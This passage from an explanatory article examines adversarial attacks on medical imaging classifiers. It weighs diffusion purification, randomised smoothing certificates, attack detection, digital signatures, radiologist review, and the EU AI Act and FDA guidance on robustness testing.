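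Purification has also done poorly in later tests. *ADBM* (2024) found that existing adaptive tests of DiffPure were still insufficient, and argues that reliable testing is worth the considerable resources it takes because it avoids a false sense of security. Attackers can also use LPIPS. An attack called DiffBreak uses measures such as LPIPS to guide broad, smooth changes that are hard for a denoiser to remove. In *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper's own purifier did much better, though an attack designed by someone other than the defence's inventors would be a more convincing test.

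Images made by a diffusion model are even harder to defend against with purification, since they already resemble what the purifier was trained to produce. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) steered a diffusion model towards images that combine features of the true class and a wrong one. Purification stopped PGD but did not meaningfully weaken this attack. But some of the images contain visible features of the wrong class, so an equivalent attack on X-rays might add signs of a second disease.

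Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, propose a defence against both kinds of attack. The defence blurs away fine detail, then uses a diffusion model to restore a sharp image. They also show that some attacks are fragile, since converting AutoAttack's images back to ordinary whole-number colour values was enough for the classifier to label about 38% of them correctly. An attacker can avoid this by rounding the image during the search.

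Their defence assumes that an object's overall shape determines its label and that fine detail can be discarded. This is reasonable for a photograph of a cockerel, but on a chest X-ray a collapsed lung may be visible only as a thin line, and on a mammogram the first sign of cancer may be a cluster of tiny specks. A purifier that replaced such detail with something plausible could cause the errors it was meant to prevent.

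### What a certificate promises

No attack, however clever, can break a valid certificate within its stated norm. Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain one for a large network. The program adds fresh random noise to many copies of the scan, classifies each copy and reports the most common answer. If there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability p, then no change with an L2 norm below

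R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. The program has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not absolute certainty.

With σ = 64 grey levels on a 224-by-224 X-ray, R is about 149 if p is 0.99. The certificate then doesn't cover raising every pixel by 2 grey levels (an L2 norm of 448) or moving one sharp edge sideways by a pixel (3,816). If p is 0.999, R is about 198, which still covers neither change but does cover erasing the faint 20-by-20 nodule (160). For an X-ray that the classifier correctly labels "nodule", the certificate would then guarantee the same label after the nodule was erased.

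A certificate also applies to the image that reaches the software. If a diffusion attack has moved a scan far from the original and the classifier gets it wrong, the software may certify that wrong answer over a large radius, because all the images close to the altered scan get the same wrong answer. A certificate is therefore no evidence that a diagnosis is correct or that the scan is unaltered.

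### Detecting attacked scans

Ma and colleagues found pixel attacks easier to detect on medical images than on photographs of everyday objects. Their detector, a second program trained on the classifier's internal features, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 against all four attacks on all three medical tasks. Earlier detectors had often scored below 0.80 on everyday photographs against some of the same attacks.

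Their explanation is that the attacks draw the network's attention away from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image, which leaves unusual features. They also report that a detector trained on FGSM or PGD recognised the other attacks perfectly. But training and testing used the same underlying scans, so the detector may have scored perfectly partly because it had already seen them.

The attacks were easy tests for the detector in two ways. First, they aimed to raise the classifier's loss as far as the budget allowed, which may push an image's features well past those of an ordinary scan. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary should be less conspicuous. Second, none of them tried to fool the detector, although an attacker with access to it could add its score to the loss. Ma and colleagues themselves expect that attacks on the diseased region could produce features that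 look normal.

Even a very good detector would raise many false alarms. If clean and attacked scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can catch 95% of attacked scans while flagging 5% of clean ones. If one scan in 1,000 is attacked, it would raise about 53 false alarms for every attack it catches.

Neither Medghalchi and colleagues nor Pal and colleagues tested a detector on their diffusion-made scans, so it is unclear whether Ma and colleagues' result applies to them. A new detector might learn to recognise traces of the image decoder, such as slight blurring, instead of the attack. It could then score well in tests but flag harmless scans that a hospital had processed with similar software. To guard against this, researchers would need to include scans that had passed through the generator without an attack.

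### Protecting the file and keeping a reader

A digital signature can reveal that an image has been altered, whatever the alteration looks like. The scanner computes a short code from the image file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the file is unchanged. Erasing a tumour or changing one pixel by one grey level makes the check fail. DICOM already defines a way to attach signatures to medical images.

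Signatures protect a scan only from changes made after it is signed, so they don't prevent attacks that use a patch on the camera lens or malicious software inside the scanner. Ordinary processing, such as resizing or compression, also invalidates the signature, so the software that does it has to check the old signature and add a new one. Every transfer between the scanner, the archive and the classifier would need this protection.

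Who holds the signing key also matters. Many of the attackers that Finlayson and colleagues worry about are legitimate senders, such as a clinic that alters its own pictures before billing an insurer. If the clinic controls the key, it can sign the altered picture. An insurer would need a signature made inside the camera or scanner, with a key that the clinic's staff cannot use.

A radiologist who reads the scan independently should still get the diagnosis right if the attack preserves it, as most of Pal and colleagues' binary images did according to their clinician. Such review offers much less protection against forgeries like those in *CT-GAN*, where the altered scans misled radiologists too, so hospitals most need digital signatures in those cases.

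Pal and colleagues recommend human oversight but warn that a wrong AI output can change the order in which scans are read or draw a radiologist's attention away from a finding. Oversight protects patients least where staff review only the scans that the classifier flags, because nobody then checks the scans in which it missed a disease. A hospital could have a radiologist read a random 5% of all scans without seeing the classifier's output. If an attacker altered 20 scans, there would be about a 64% chance that the sample included at least one of them, though the hospital might still mistake the misclassification for an ordinary error.

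### What regulators ask of developers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

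According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices.

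*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to deceive a model, among the threats to AI-enabled devices, along with data poisoning and model theft. The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity recommends threat modelling, penetration testing and controls that protect data integrity. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but US law separately requires makers of connected devices to show reasonable assurance that the devices are secure.

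None of these texts sets a norm, a budget or a minimum accuracy under attack. The AI Act leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. A developer could therefore test a classifier with PGD at 1/255, report the result accurately, and never try a generated image. Pal and colleagues argue that regulatory testing should include generative attacks alongside pixel noise. Such a test would be informative only if the developer reran each attack against the finished system, including its defences, and had radiologists check that the altered scans still showed the original diagnosis.
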